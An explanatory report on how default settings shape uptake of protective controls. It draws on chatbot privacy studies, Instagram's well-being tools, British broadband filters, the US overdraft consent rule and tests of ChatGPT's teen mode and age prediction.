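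These studies measure who starts a memory, not how many people leave the feature on. The 96% would be the same whether 1% or half of users had turned memory off. But the donated data give a rough lower limit on how many participants had used memory. ChatGPT had saved at least one memory for 65 of Dash and colleagues' 80 participants, so at least 81% had the feature on at some point, though some may have turned it off later.

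### How many people have used the controls

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly. About 54% did not know that companies could use their data to improve a model. When asked whether they could opt out, 77% were unsure and only 14% knew that they could. People who don't know they can opt out are unlikely to have done so, so probably no more than 14% of this group had. The survey was conducted in June and July 2024, and more people may know about the option now.

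The 14% in the American survey is instead the share of people seeking emotional support from chatbots who said they had used the opt-out. Each of the 354 participants saw four of nine controls, so only about 157 people answered about each one. A quarter of those asked about deleting an entire account said they had done it, and 4% of those asked about processing chats only on their own device said they had used that option.

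Kaleva and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans, all assigned female at birth, who had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health. Three had used the chatbot's privacy and security settings, for example to turn off memory, opt out of training or start temporary chats. Six had deleted conversations, some only to tidy up. Those who took no precautions said, among other reasons, that they weren't worried, didn't know what the options were, or trusted the company.

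Three out of 18 is 17%, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how many such users change their settings. The researchers didn't choose participants at random. They sought a balance of states, ages, health topics and levels of concern about privacy. This is a good way to hear a wide range of reasons, but it makes the sample a poor guide to how common each one is. Even if the 18 people had been chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 41%.

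### Concern without settings

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, participants on average agreed that they had privacy concerns about their chats and disagreed that those chats would stay private.

People seem to act on privacy concerns more by withholding information than by changing settings. In Kaleva and colleagues' interviews, 15 of the 18 participants had withheld information such as their name or details of their health, while 3 had used the settings. About half of Grosse and Ebert's participants said that they either never entered sensitive information or always edited it first.

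People who withhold information from a chatbot can miss out on help they might have sought if they had trusted its deletion button. For example, one of Kaleva and colleagues' participants wanted to ask about miscarriage but decided not to, because she didn't want to share that with the chatbot.

Privacy also seems to have little influence on which chatbot people choose. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*. Fourteen chose a tool mainly because it was popular, and ten of them took popularity as a sign that the tool was secure. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to establish what users in general need.

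### What people think the switches do

The emotional support survey was mainly an experiment on how people judge the controls. The researchers examined 87 chatbot apps and identified nine controls, including a memory switch, a training opt-out and two forms of deletion. They then asked participants to imagine a new chatbot with one of these controls, and to rate how the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot, their sense of protection, and how helpful they expected the chatbot to be.

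Deleting a conversation did best of the nine options. The odds that a participant would give a higher willingness rating were 69% lower for the training opt-out than for deletion, and 60% lower for the memory switch. The training opt-out ranked last for how protected it made participants feel. The memory switch did about as well as deletion on expected helpfulness, since many people wanted a chatbot that knew their history.

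A training opt-out could rank far below a delete button in these comparisons and still make people more willing to use a chatbot, because the statistical model compares each control with deletion.

Participants' written answers help explain the ranking. Some did not know whether their chats would train only their own chatbot or everybody's. Others first learned from the opt-out's description that a company might train on their chats, and felt less safe. A third group understood the control and resented giving a company valuable data for free. The researchers excluded anyone who failed at least two questions about what the controls did, so confusion may be more common among ordinary users.

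People understood deletion better but did not fully trust it. Among participants, 34% doubted that the controls in general would work as promised, and 17% thought no control could protect them. Of the 18 people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed, 15 expected the company to keep copies of what they deleted.

They had some grounds for this. In May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumers' ChatGPT data, including chats they had deleted, according to *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025). The order doesn't reliably show how OpenAI handles deleted chats today, but it does show that a court can make a company keep deleted chats even if the company intended to erase them.

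People can also overestimate what these settings do. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which users often assumed that deleting data or opting out of training removes what a model has already learned. Researchers have not found a reliable way to remove it.

### Putting the switches in view

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) tested whether people would use the controls if they saw them at the right moment. Ten computer science students did tasks such as summarising emails and searching contracts in a copy of ChatGPT. The documents contained names, addresses and social security numbers, and the students did not know the study was about privacy.

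In the first session, the memory and training switches were in the settings menu, as in the real product, and nobody used them. In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing certain kinds of personal information. It offered to disguise the information and included shortcuts to the two switches. Eight students noticed or explored the shortcuts, and five used at least one. Four opted out of training and two turned off memory.

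Some of the students who changed nothing had considered changing a setting. One said she would opt out of training, then read ChatGPT's description of the setting and decided to keep sharing. Most who left memory on thought it made the chatbot more useful or saved them from repeating instructions. The test exaggerated that benefit, because turning memory off in the copy made the chatbot forget earlier messages in the same conversation, which the real switch does not do.

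The students' behaviour fits the earlier evidence that people often leave a setting unchanged because they never come across it. But every student saw the panel in the second session, so practice could account for some of the change. The personal information in the documents was also mostly not their own. The panel could also backfire. After refusing to let his data be used for training and turning off memory, one student stopped disguising personal information because he trusted the company's promise. If a switch does less than people think, using it can lead them to share more.

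### How companies ask

OpenAI trains on consumers' chats by default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of six American developers' policies, found that OpenAI and Microsoft described ways to opt out of training, while Google and Meta gave no clear way to do so. Meta has let people in Europe object through a form, but it does not appear to have published how many have objected.

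Even people who have opted out may not be sure that their choice still applies. In *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), one user complained that a ChatGPT policy update had switched data sharing back on. Another complained that they could no longer follow the guides to opting out because OpenAI had renamed the setting. These individual complaints don't show how often either problem occurs.

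Anthropic changed its default for training data in 2025. Until September, its policy was to train on consumers' chats with Claude only if they had explicitly agreed. On 28 August, it announced that it would ask everyone on its consumer plans to decide. New users would choose when they signed up, and existing users would see a pop-up. After 8 October, existing users had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic would keep new or resumed chats for five years if the user allowed training and for 30 days if they refused.

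Anthropic presented its new training-data policy as giving users a choice. But The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* reports that the pop-up had a large black "Accept" button and a small training switch that was already on. Anyone who pressed the button without touching the switch agreed to training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classifies the policy as opt-out and says Anthropic may still process some content from people who refuse.

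Anthropic's pop-up set an answer in advance, so it was not an active choice in the strict sense. But it showed the switch to every existing user, unlike a setting deep in a menu. More people probably refused than if Anthropic had changed the default without a pop-up, and fewer than if the switch had started with no position selected. In Ofcom's sign-up trial, preselecting an option changed what many adults chose, even though they could reverse it with one click.

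Since every continuing user had to answer, Anthropic must know what share refused, but it does not appear to have released that number. It would be the best evidence yet on how people respond to a training setting they have seen.

Apple's tracking prompt is closer to an active choice. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to request permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt preselects neither permission nor refusal, and apps may not track anyone who hasn't agreed.

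Firms have published very different consent rates, partly because they count different people. An iPhone owner can refuse all requests for consent in advance and never see a prompt. Suppose 300 of an app's 1,000 users have refused in advance, and 280 of the other 700 agree when asked. The consent rate is then 40% among people who saw the prompt and 28% among all users. Rates also depend on which apps a firm measures, since people may trust a weather app more or less than a game.

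The tracking prompt is a better comparison for training settings than for memory settings. Refusing tracking or training usually leaves the product unchanged, so people have little reason to agree apart from goodwill or haste. Turning off memory removes a feature, and the students who kept it on mostly did so because they wanted that feature.

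## What happened when the same tool was switched on by default?

More people end up with a safety tool when a company turns it on for them, although many turn it off if they have to look at the setting first. Fewer than 2% of teenagers used Instagram's break reminder while it was opt-in. Meta turned it on by default in 2024 and has since reported that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 keep the group of restrictions that includes it, but they need a parent's permission to remove them. In Britain, 8% of Sky's new broadband customers accepted a content filter when they signed up. After Sky began turning the filter on for customers who ignored its request to choose, 30% to 40% of its customers had it.

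These figures come from social media and broadband. ChatGPT's content filter changed in a similar way when it no longer required a link to a parent, but OpenAI does not appear to have published how many teenagers had the filter before or after the change.

### Instagram's break reminder and Quiet Mode

Most of the public evidence about the Instagram tools comes from a federal trial that began in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Four states accused Meta of designing its platforms to hook young users and misleading the public about their safety. The trial ended in what Meta calls an agreement with the attorneys general, so the witnesses' accounts are sworn testimony, not court findings.

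Meta launched the reminder, Take a Break, in December 2021. People could ask for a prompt after 10, 20 or 30 minutes in a single visit to the app, according to Meta's *Well-being tools*. Quiet Mode, which silences notifications, followed in 2023. Both were off by default. Adoption was 1.8% for Take a Break and 8.7% for Quiet Mode in internal documents shown to jurors, according to eNCA's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026).

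Meta had given the public a different measure. The day before he testified to Congress in December 2021, Mosseri wrote in *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online* (2021) that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders in early tests kept them on. The post did not say what share of teenagers had set them.

### Why the usage figures differ

George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, gave the jury much lower figures than 1.8%. A separate set of figures comes from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by school districts suing Meta and other companies. The plaintiffs chose which internal documents to quote and had an interest in winning the case.

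| Tool | Share | What the figure counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take a Break | 1.8% | Teenagers who used the feature | Internal document shown at the trial |
| Take a Break | 0.45% | "Adoption rate", population not stated | School districts' brief |
| Take a Break | Under 0.165% | Teenagers who turned it on and then took the break | Volichenko |
| Instagram's "excessive-use features" | About 0.2% | Teenagers who use Instagram at least weekly | Volichenko |
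| Quiet Mode | 8.7% | Adoption | Internal document shown at the trial |
| Quiet Mode | 0.26% | All Instagram users | School districts' brief |

The highest figure for Take a Break, 1.8%, is the share of teenagers who had the reminder on, while the lowest, 0.165%, is the share who took a break. If both figures cover the same teenagers and the same period, about one in eleven of those with the reminder on acted on it. Some of the others may never have seen a reminder because their visits were too short, and others probably saw it and carried on. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that people could dismiss it with a tap, according to *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (Ortutay, 2026).

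Counting all users instead of only teenagers can't fully explain why one figure for Quiet Mode use is 0.26% and the other is 8.7%. Under-18s held about 6% of Instagram's daily active accounts in the United States, according to Meta's answers to the Senate. If teenagers were 6% of users and 8.7% of them used Quiet Mode, those teenagers alone would be about 0.5% of all users, twice the 0.26% in the brief. The two figures must also differ in date, country or what counted as using the tool. The lower one may come from soon after the launch.

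Even the 8.7% is far below what teenagers told Meta to expect. The school districts' brief quotes internal research in which teenagers said they "would unanimously use a feature that limited notifications to certain times of the day". They may have overestimated their interest or never found the setting.

### Why the tools stayed opt-in

*Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Volichenko's testimony that his team argued for turning Take a Break on automatically for younger teenagers, and that the company did not approve it. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, meaning Meta's measures of how long and how often people use its products. According to eNCA, he also said that leaders refused to turn Quiet Mode on by default for younger teenagers, and that this kept its use low because the setting was hard to find.

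Concern inside the company about falling usage was part of the obstacle. According to The Next Web, Volichenko described "a lot of fear" of large declines, because several levels of leadership would have had to report a drop to their superiors and explain it.

The school districts' brief describes an earlier refusal, before the 2021 launch. The team wanted to test Take a Break as an opt-out setting for new teenage users, but leaders considered this a "one-way door" because turning off a safety feature once it was on for everyone would look bad. Meta launched the opt-in version instead. It had predicted that more than 99% of teenage users would not use this version, and that it would not affect time spent or revenue.

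When Meta refused to run the test, it also gave up the best chance to measure the effect of the default. It could have turned the reminder on for a random half of new teenage users and left it off for the rest, then compared how many had it on a few months later and how long each group spent on Instagram. Without such a test, the main evidence that a default reminder would have reduced use is a forecast by Meta's staff, who knew the product well.

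### Hidden like counts

Meta tested one protective change before deciding whether to make it a default. In 2019 Instagram announced a test that hid the number of likes on posts, in the hope that users would compare themselves with others less. Meta's researchers found that hiding the counts reduced comparisons based on likes among both teenagers and adults, according to internal documents quoted in the school districts' brief. It also reduced advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%.

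Meta shelved the project and then released it as an opt-in setting in 2021. According to one internal document, 0.72% of users turned it on, fewer than Meta had estimated. Among young users, 3.48% turned it on between January 2023 and March 2025.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had written that he was "unconvinced" a full release would be positive, so cost may not have been the only reason for the decision. Still, the case suggests how much a company can lose by making a tested protection optional. The opt-in version may also have been weaker for the few who chose it, because a teenager who hides likes alone still has friends who can see and talk about theirs, whereas nobody can compare counts if Instagram hides them for everyone.

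### Meta's replies

Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, pointed out that even the tiny percentages amounted to hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and Volichenko agreed. A tool that helps 200,000 people is worth having. But if 200,000 teenagers were 0.2% of the total, Instagram had about 100 million teenage users, and nearly all of them weren't using the tool.

Stekloff also established that the reminder would not suit everyone, because someone who opens Instagram many times a day for a few minutes at a time could have a serious problem and never trigger it. That is a good reason not to expect too much from the tool, whether it is on or off by default. When Stekloff asked whether Meta's announcement was a sham, Volichenko said it was accurate, and that he had objected to the goal because it wasn't ambitious enough.

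Mosseri replied that most teenagers did not want the reminder. His 2021 post offers some support for this, since it said Instagram would send teenagers notifications suggesting they turn it on. But it is not clear how many received a notification or took it in. In Ofcom's trial of prompts about a content filter, fewer than half of the participants remembered the prompt afterwards. According to the school districts' brief, Meta staff had written in 2019 that most users didn't know about its tools and were unlikely to look for them in settings.

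Mosseri also told the court that the early figures were "entirely moot" because Meta had since made the reminder a default, Michigan Public reports. A lawyer for Colorado replied that the states had already sued by then. Meta made the change in September 2024, nearly three years after it launched Take a Break, according to The Jerusalem Post. A teenager who was 15 and a half at launch had turned 18 before the reminder was on by default. Mosseri is right, though, that the old uptake figure poorly describes which current users have the tool.

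He thought it was unfair to judge Meta by one feature, since it had released many. Several small protections could add up to a large one. But if nearly all are opt-in, the same few people may be turning on most of them, and adding up each one's users would overstate how many people they reach.

### Teen Accounts after the change

In April 2025, about seven months after launching Teen Accounts, Meta said that at least 54 million were active and that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had stayed under the restrictions. In September it said that over nine in ten active teen accounts still had the protections against unwanted content. Both figures are in Meta's *Working With Parents and New Technology to Enroll More Teens* (2025).

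The figure for all teen accounts is lower than the 97% for users under 16, but it is better evidence of a default effect because it includes 16- and 17-year-olds, who can change the settings themselves. Users under 16 need a parent's approval to loosen the restrictions, so the 97% reflects that requirement as well as the default.

Meta has not given a separate figure for the older group, but a rough minimum can be calculated. Suppose half the accounts belong to 16- and 17-year-olds, and 97% of the younger half keep the content protections. For the total to reach 90%, at least 83% of the older half must keep them too. If only a quarter of accounts belong to the older group, the minimum falls to 69%. So most older teenagers have probably kept a default they could have changed without asking anyone, and a figure for them alone would be far more informative than the 97%.

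Subtracting the 1.8% from either figure to get a default effect of 90 or 95 points would be misleading, because the 1.8% describes one reminder, while the later figures describe a bundle of settings and a set of content protections. It is also unclear how closely the default version resembles the tool that few people chose. Witnesses and reporters treat them as the same feature, but Ipsos (2025), in a survey of American parents, described the time controls in Teen Accounts as daily limit reminders and muted notifications at night. A daily limit counts short visits that the original reminder would have missed.

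A closer comparison would be between the share of 16- and 17-year-olds who had a break reminder on before September 2024 and the share a year later. Mosseri said in court that usage had "significantly improved", but that would be true of any default that worked. Meta doesn't appear to have published the later share.

The figures also leave out teenagers who gave an adult birthday and whom Meta hasn't identified. Meta has begun using AI to find them, and it lets people change their settings if they think it has made a mistake. WTOP's *Meta expands teen accounts to Facebook and Messenger* (2025) reports that Meta concedes "no system is perfect". Some teenagers may have responded to the new restrictions by opening an account with a false age, avoiding the protections without lowering the 97%.

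A high share of accounts with protections on doesn't show that teenagers are better off, because someone can have a reminder on and swipe it away every night. An internal document cited in *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) suggested that products such as Take a Break and Quiet Mode served as "proof points" but weren't effective at reducing the behaviours they targeted. Turning such a tool on by default would bring it to many more people without making it work better for each of them.

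Parents' approval is also weak evidence of a benefit. In the Ipsos survey, 93% of parents called the time controls somewhat or very helpful, but they were judging a description of the protections and may not have seen any effect on their child. The evidence from Meta's critics is also weak. TIME (2025) reports research by child advocacy groups in which nearly 60% of 13- to 15-year-olds had encountered unsafe content and unwanted messages on Instagram in the previous six months. Meta called the research biased. Without a comparable figure from before Teen Accounts, it is unclear whether the rate rose, fell or stayed the same.

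### British broadband filters

British broadband companies tried several ways of offering similar filters, which block pornography and some other content for the whole household. Under a deal with the government, the four largest companies had to ask new customers whether they wanted one. Ofcom published the results in 2014 and 2015.

| Provider | How it offered the filter | Share with the filter |
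| --- | --- | --- |
| TalkTalk, at first | Customers chose whether to turn it on | 20% |
| TalkTalk, 2014 | A choice with the filter's box already ticked | 36% of new customers |
| BT, 2014 | An unavoidable choice at sign-up | 5% of new customers |
| Sky, 2014 | An unavoidable choice at sign-up | 8% of new customers |
| Virgin Media, 2014 | The same, but engineers often skipped it | 4% of new customers |
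| Sky, 2015 | On if the customer ignored a request to choose | 30% to 40% of customers |

TalkTalk offers the cleanest comparison because the company and the tool stayed the same. Filter uptake rose 16 percentage points when TalkTalk ticked the box in advance. The figures come from *Ofcom report shows consumers don’t want filters* by Open Rights Group, which campaigns against such filtering. TalkTalk did not assign customers to the two designs at random, and years of public debate about online pornography could account for part of the rise. But the size is plausible, because preselecting a filter in Ofcom's later experiments added 18 points among adults and 15 among teenagers, compared with preselecting nothing.

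The 2014 results at BT, Sky and Virgin Media are harder to explain. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Netizens Unmoved by ISP-level Porn Filters* reports that these providers' filters also turned on if customers clicked "next" through the set-up screens. If so, over 90% of new customers at BT and Sky turned off a filter that was on by default. Open Rights Group concludes that people don't want filters, which is the simplest explanation for the customers who saw the screen and declined.

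ITPro's *Just one in seven households use porn filters* reports that Virgin Media offered the choice to only 35% of its customers, because visiting engineers often ran the set-up and skipped the question. If the 4% is a share of all new customers, about 11% of those offered the filter accepted it.

The figures also include households with no children, because the 2014 report did not separate them. If a quarter of BT's new customers had children and only those customers turned on the filter, the 5% would be 20% of families. Surveys of parents give higher figures. Ofcom found in 2017 that about two in five parents of children aged 5 to 15 used a network filter, according to ISPreview. An adult living alone who turns off a children's filter has made a sensible choice, so a measure of protection shouldn't count it as a failure.

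By 2015, filter use had become much higher at Sky than at the other providers. The BBC's *Porn filters not widely used in UK says Ofcom* puts it at 30% to 40% for Sky, 14% for TalkTalk, 12% for Virgin Media and 6% for BT. Sky had begun contacting customers and turning the filter on if they didn't answer. Customers could refuse or not reply, whereas a new customer at a set-up screen has to press something to get online. A default has more influence over people who never look at it, which probably explains why Sky's new approach reached so many more homes than its sign-up screen had.

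Sky's figure rose from 8% to at least 30%, but the two numbers are hard to compare because the first covers new customers and the second covers customers more broadly. TalkTalk's figure fell from 36% to 14%, more likely because the group of customers counted had changed than because many customers had suddenly turned the filter off.

Sky also decided to turn the filter on automatically for all new customers, who could then change the setting. The head of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, called default filters a "no-brainer" because they protect children while leaving adults free to remove them. Sky's figures support his claim about protecting children only if a filter works as well when parents didn't choose it. Of the people who had adopted filters, 97% told Ofcom they were useful, but some of them had wanted a filter enough to turn it on themselves. Families who got one because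 they ignored a message may be less interested in it and less likely to adjust it as their children grow up.

### Two-step login at Google

In 2021, Google began automatically enrolling people in two-step login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a tap on the owner's phone, in addition to the password. It later reported that account hijackings fell among the people it had enrolled.

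The number of hijacked accounts is a more useful measure than the number of people with the setting on, because hijacking is the harm the tool is meant to prevent. For a break reminder, the equivalent result would be less late-night use or better sleep. A fall in hijackings over time could still have other causes, such as better detection of suspicious logins, and people enrolled first may differ from those who weren't.

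Account owners also have little reason to turn off two-step login, which adds a small delay but doesn't stop them from doing anything they want to do. A break reminder interrupts something the teenager has chosen to do. People might therefore be more likely to keep a default login check than a default limit on a chatbot, even if both were equally easy to turn off.

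## When does a setting that is on fail to protect?

A default doesn't protect people who opt out of it. After American regulators required consent for overdraft fees on debit card purchases in 2010, some large banks got two-thirds of their heaviest overdrafters to accept the fees within months. A default also doesn't protect people the product fails to recognise as needing it. OpenAI's age prediction software at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. Even when the setting is on for the right person, it may do little. In October 2026, Common Sense Media reported that its testers had discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen ChatGPT accounts newly linked to a parent's, and that no parent account received an alert.

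### The overdraft default

A bank charges an overdraft fee when it lets a payment through even though the account holds too little money. The average fee at American banks was $27 before 2010, so a $5 sandwich could cost $32.

The default changed in 2010, when US banks began to need a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on cash machine withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases, according to a study by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2014). The rule applied to new accounts from 1 July and to existing accounts soon afterwards. If a customer did nothing, the bank would usually decline a transaction that would overdraw the account, without charging a fee.

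*When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) explains that the regulators took the idea from automatic pension enrolment. They expected most people to stay with the default, and they particularly wanted to help those who overdrew repeatedly. They also tried to stop banks from getting round the rule. Customers had to agree actively, for example by ticking a box, and banks had to keep the notice separate from the small print and offer the same account terms to people who refused.

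Most customers stayed with the default. At the end of 2010, customers had agreed to overdraft fees on only 15% of accounts at a group of large banks. But customers who overdrew frequently were much more likely to agree.

| Customers | Share who had agreed to overdraft fees by late 2010 |
| --- | --- |
| One large bank: fewer than 4 overdrafts a year | 21% |
| One large bank: 4 to 9 overdrafts a year | 41% |
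| One large bank: 10 or more overdrafts a year | 53% |
| Group of large banks: all accounts | 15% |
| Group of large banks: more than 10 overdrafts in six months | 45% |
| The same heavy users, at the banks where most people agreed | 66% |

When a few people suffer most of the harm, the share of all users who keep a setting is a poor measure of how much harm it prevents. With bank overdrafts, 85% of accounts kept the protection. About 8% of accounts paid almost 75% of all overdraft fees, according to CFPB's *Data Point* (2017). Similarly, if 95% of teenagers kept a night-time limit on a chatbot, and the other 5% were the ones who used it until three in the morning, the limit would not prevent most of the late-night use.

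People who kept the overdraft default seem to have benefited. Customers who had agreed to overdraft fees paid almost $260 per account a year in overdraft and similar charges, compared with just over $35 for those who had not, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Weighs In (Again) On Overdraft-Protection Policies*. Much of that gap exists because people who overdraw often were more likely to agree to the fees. It is fairer to compare only frequent overdrafters. Among them, the typical customer who had not agreed overdrew just four fewer times a year than the typical customer who had, but paid 13 fewer fees, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues third report on checking account overdraft services* (2017). At $30 a fee, that is $390 a year.

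### How banks got people to leave

Banks made it very easy to accept the fees. Willis describes stamped, addressed cards with one box to tick, buttons on cash machines, and staff who stood beside the machines pitching the service. Banks telephoned frequent overdrafters at home. They also made new customers tick one of two boxes, and some kept existing customers out of online banking until they had clicked yes or no. These customers had to choose instead of being left with the default, and refusing the fees took them as much effort as accepting.

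Keeping the default could even take more effort than giving it up, because banks kept asking customers who had refused. In one survey, almost half of those who had agreed said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Many also misunderstood the choice. Sixty per cent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, although no such fee existed, and nearly two-thirds wanted to avoid bounced paper cheques, which the rule did not affect.

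Some people did not know they had switched away from the default. In a 2012 survey, over half of those who had paid one of these fees in the past year did not believe they had agreed to them.

Banks also began their campaigns before the rule took effect, while customers still had overdraft coverage, and their advertisements urged people not to "lose" that protection. People's reluctance to give up what they have usually keeps them on the default setting, but here it helped banks persuade them to keep the coverage.

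Some heavy overdrafters may have wanted the coverage, since someone with no savings might reasonably pay a $30 fee to fill the car and get to work. But over 75% of people who had recently overdrawn said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee, and most people have a cheaper source of money on the day they overdraw, such as a credit card. Some of the survey evidence comes from campaigners against the fees, and people may misremember why they ticked a box. Willis claims that banks could defeat the default largely within the letter of the law, but does not claim to know which customers were better off.

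### Four conditions for a slippery default

Willis calls a default "slippery" if it holds fewer people than its makers intended. A protective default is likely to be slippery when:

1. a company loses enough from it to spend money fighting it;
2. the company can reach people at a time when they can leave;
3. people find the choice confusing;
4. people are unsure what they want.

Confusion and uncertainty can also make people more likely to keep a default, as they do in pension plans. A default or a salesperson can easily sway people who don't know what to choose. Employers and pension providers generally gain when employees join a plan, so nobody calls employees to talk them out of joining.

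Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, distinguish the effort of making a change from the effort of understanding it. People stay with a default when changing it takes effort, but a default that is merely hard to understand may not keep them, because they can leave it without knowing what they are giving up. If a chatbot company made a protective setting easy to turn off but explained it badly, many users could therefore turn it off.

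Credit cards provide some evidence that the company's motive matters. At about the same time as the overdraft rule, another American law required card issuers to get customers' consent before charging them for exceeding their credit limit. The default worked the same way, but other rules effectively capped the fee at $35 a month, and most issuers decided that the money was not worth a campaign for consent. The two products differ in other ways, so the cap may not be the whole explanation.

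### Do chatbots meet the conditions?

AI companies can reach their users even more easily than banks can, because a chatbot could suggest a different setting in the middle of a conversation, while a bank has to telephone a customer or wait for a visit. The earlier survey of training opt-outs also found that many users are confused about what the settings do. And many have conflicting preferences, since they worry about privacy but like a chatbot that remembers them.

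Whether a company has a motive to push people off a default depends on the setting. OpenAI has no such motive now, because it already trains on consumers' chats by default. If a law turned training off until users agreed to it, OpenAI would lose data unless it could persuade them, and all four conditions would hold. Willis made a similar prediction about web tracking in 2013. By then, Microsoft had announced a browser that would, by default, ask websites not to track people, and tracking firms had promptly said they would ignore the request.

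A locked default is harder for a company to undermine. A teenager cannot turn off ChatGPT's "Reduce sensitive content" by agreeing to a pop-up, but the company could still try to persuade a parent who can change the setting.

Study Mode is easier to leave. Since the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, students who ask for help with an assignment often see a pop-up with a "Show me the answer" option. Common Sense Media saw it in 43% of responses on a 13-year-old's account during Study Hours set by a parent, and in 90% on a 17-year-old's account without a linked parent. The pop-up offers students an easy way out when they are most tempted to take it. OpenAI says the option gives teenagers agency over how they learn, and some may use it to check work they have finished. But it can weaken the default even if OpenAI had no commercial motive for adding it.

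The teenagers who most need a limit may also be the most likely to remove it by unlinking their account from a parent's. A teenager who talks to ChatGPT for hours every night has more reason to unlink than one who uses it twice a week for French homework. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many teenagers unlink, or how their use compares with that of teenagers who stay linked.

### Teenagers the default misses

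A teenager who registers with an adult's date of birth gets ChatGPT's teen mode only if the age prediction software notices.

OpenAI does not appear to have published error rates for its age-classification software. The best available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The investigation found that the software had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, and estimated that about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week.

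Even if the software misses 12% of 100 million minors, probably fewer than 12 million miss out on teen mode, because a minor who gives their real age gets it whatever the software predicts. If 30 million of the 100 million had claimed to be adults, and the software missed 12% of those, 3.6 million would be in the adult version.

The error rate could be much higher than 12% for teenagers who lie about their age. According to OpenAI, the software uses the user's stated age as one of its signals, so a false adult birth date raises its estimate of their age. If it missed half of the 30 million minors, 15 million would be in the adult version. But the 12% figure dates from early 2026, when OpenAI was still planning its adult mode, and the software may have improved since.

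Common Sense Media tested whether the software would detect a child using an account registered to an adult. Its testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then acted like young teenagers for seven days. They sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also said outright that they were 13. The software did not move any of the accounts to the teen mode.

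ChatGPT's replies nevertheless took the stated age into account. One included a sentence beginning "At 13", according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), an article by a member of the Common Sense team. A parent who read that reply could easily assume the teen protections were on.

The test shows that someone can tell ChatGPT they are 13 and still be in the adult version a week later. It can't produce an error rate, because it used only a few accounts, all in the San Francisco area. A week may also be too short for software that looks at how long an account has existed and how it is used over time. OpenAI might also have good reason not to rely on one statement, since adults write fiction, make jokes and ask questions on behalf of their children.

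Some children would be hard to detect even with better software. The signals OpenAI describes come from an account, so they aren't available when a child uses ChatGPT without logging in. A logged-out child has no linked parent either. OpenAI also stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has proved their age, so it won't detect a child who borrows a verified parent's account.

The teen mode can also end too early. If OpenAI wrongly concludes that a teenager with a linked account is turning 18, the parent receives a notice but cannot correct the mistake. Only the teenager can verify their age, and one who prefers the adult version has little reason to do so. OpenAI advises the parent to talk to the teenager about it.

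### Adults the default catches

Age prediction also puts some adults in the teen mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from some of them, but complaints don't show how common the error is. OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is "not perfect" and does not appear to have published how often this mistake happens either.

ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. If about 100 million are minors, at least 900 million are adults, and wrongly classifying even 1% of those adults as minors would put at least 9 million of them in the teen mode.

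Catching more minors usually means misclassifying more adults. Suppose the software caught 88% of 100 million minors and wrongly flagged 5% of 900 million adults. The teen mode would then include 88 million minors and 45 million adults, so about a third of its users would be adults.

When an updated age prediction moves an adult into teen mode, ChatGPT emails them and shows a prompt to verify their age. To leave teen mode, the adult opens Settings, selects Account, Age, and "Verify age", and sends Persona a selfie or ID. Once Persona confirms they are an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen protections, though this can take a short time.

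Some accounts aren't eligible for age verification, though in November 2026 a fault in OpenAI's mobile apps was showing them the "Verify age" option anyway. Other people can verify their age but don't want to. According to TechRadar, many of the adults affected objected less to the extra step than to handing over more personal information because software had misjudged their age.

Adults wrongly placed in the teen mode have a reason to complain, which teenagers in the adult version usually lack. If OpenAI adjusted the software mainly in response to complaints, the software would tend to misclassify fewer adults and miss more teenagers.

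### Alerts that did not arrive

Common Sense Media's assessment also tested ChatGPT with teen mode on. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August 2026, before ChatGPT for Teens launched, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. The organisation rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s.

One test measured how long a teenager would have to talk about a crisis before a linked parent was alerted. The testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. They played four characters: a 14-year-old who wanted to end her life, a 13-year-old who was cutting herself, and two older girls with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them included explicit statements about the danger, but none triggered an alert.

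Alerts did arrive in longer tests on other linked accounts.

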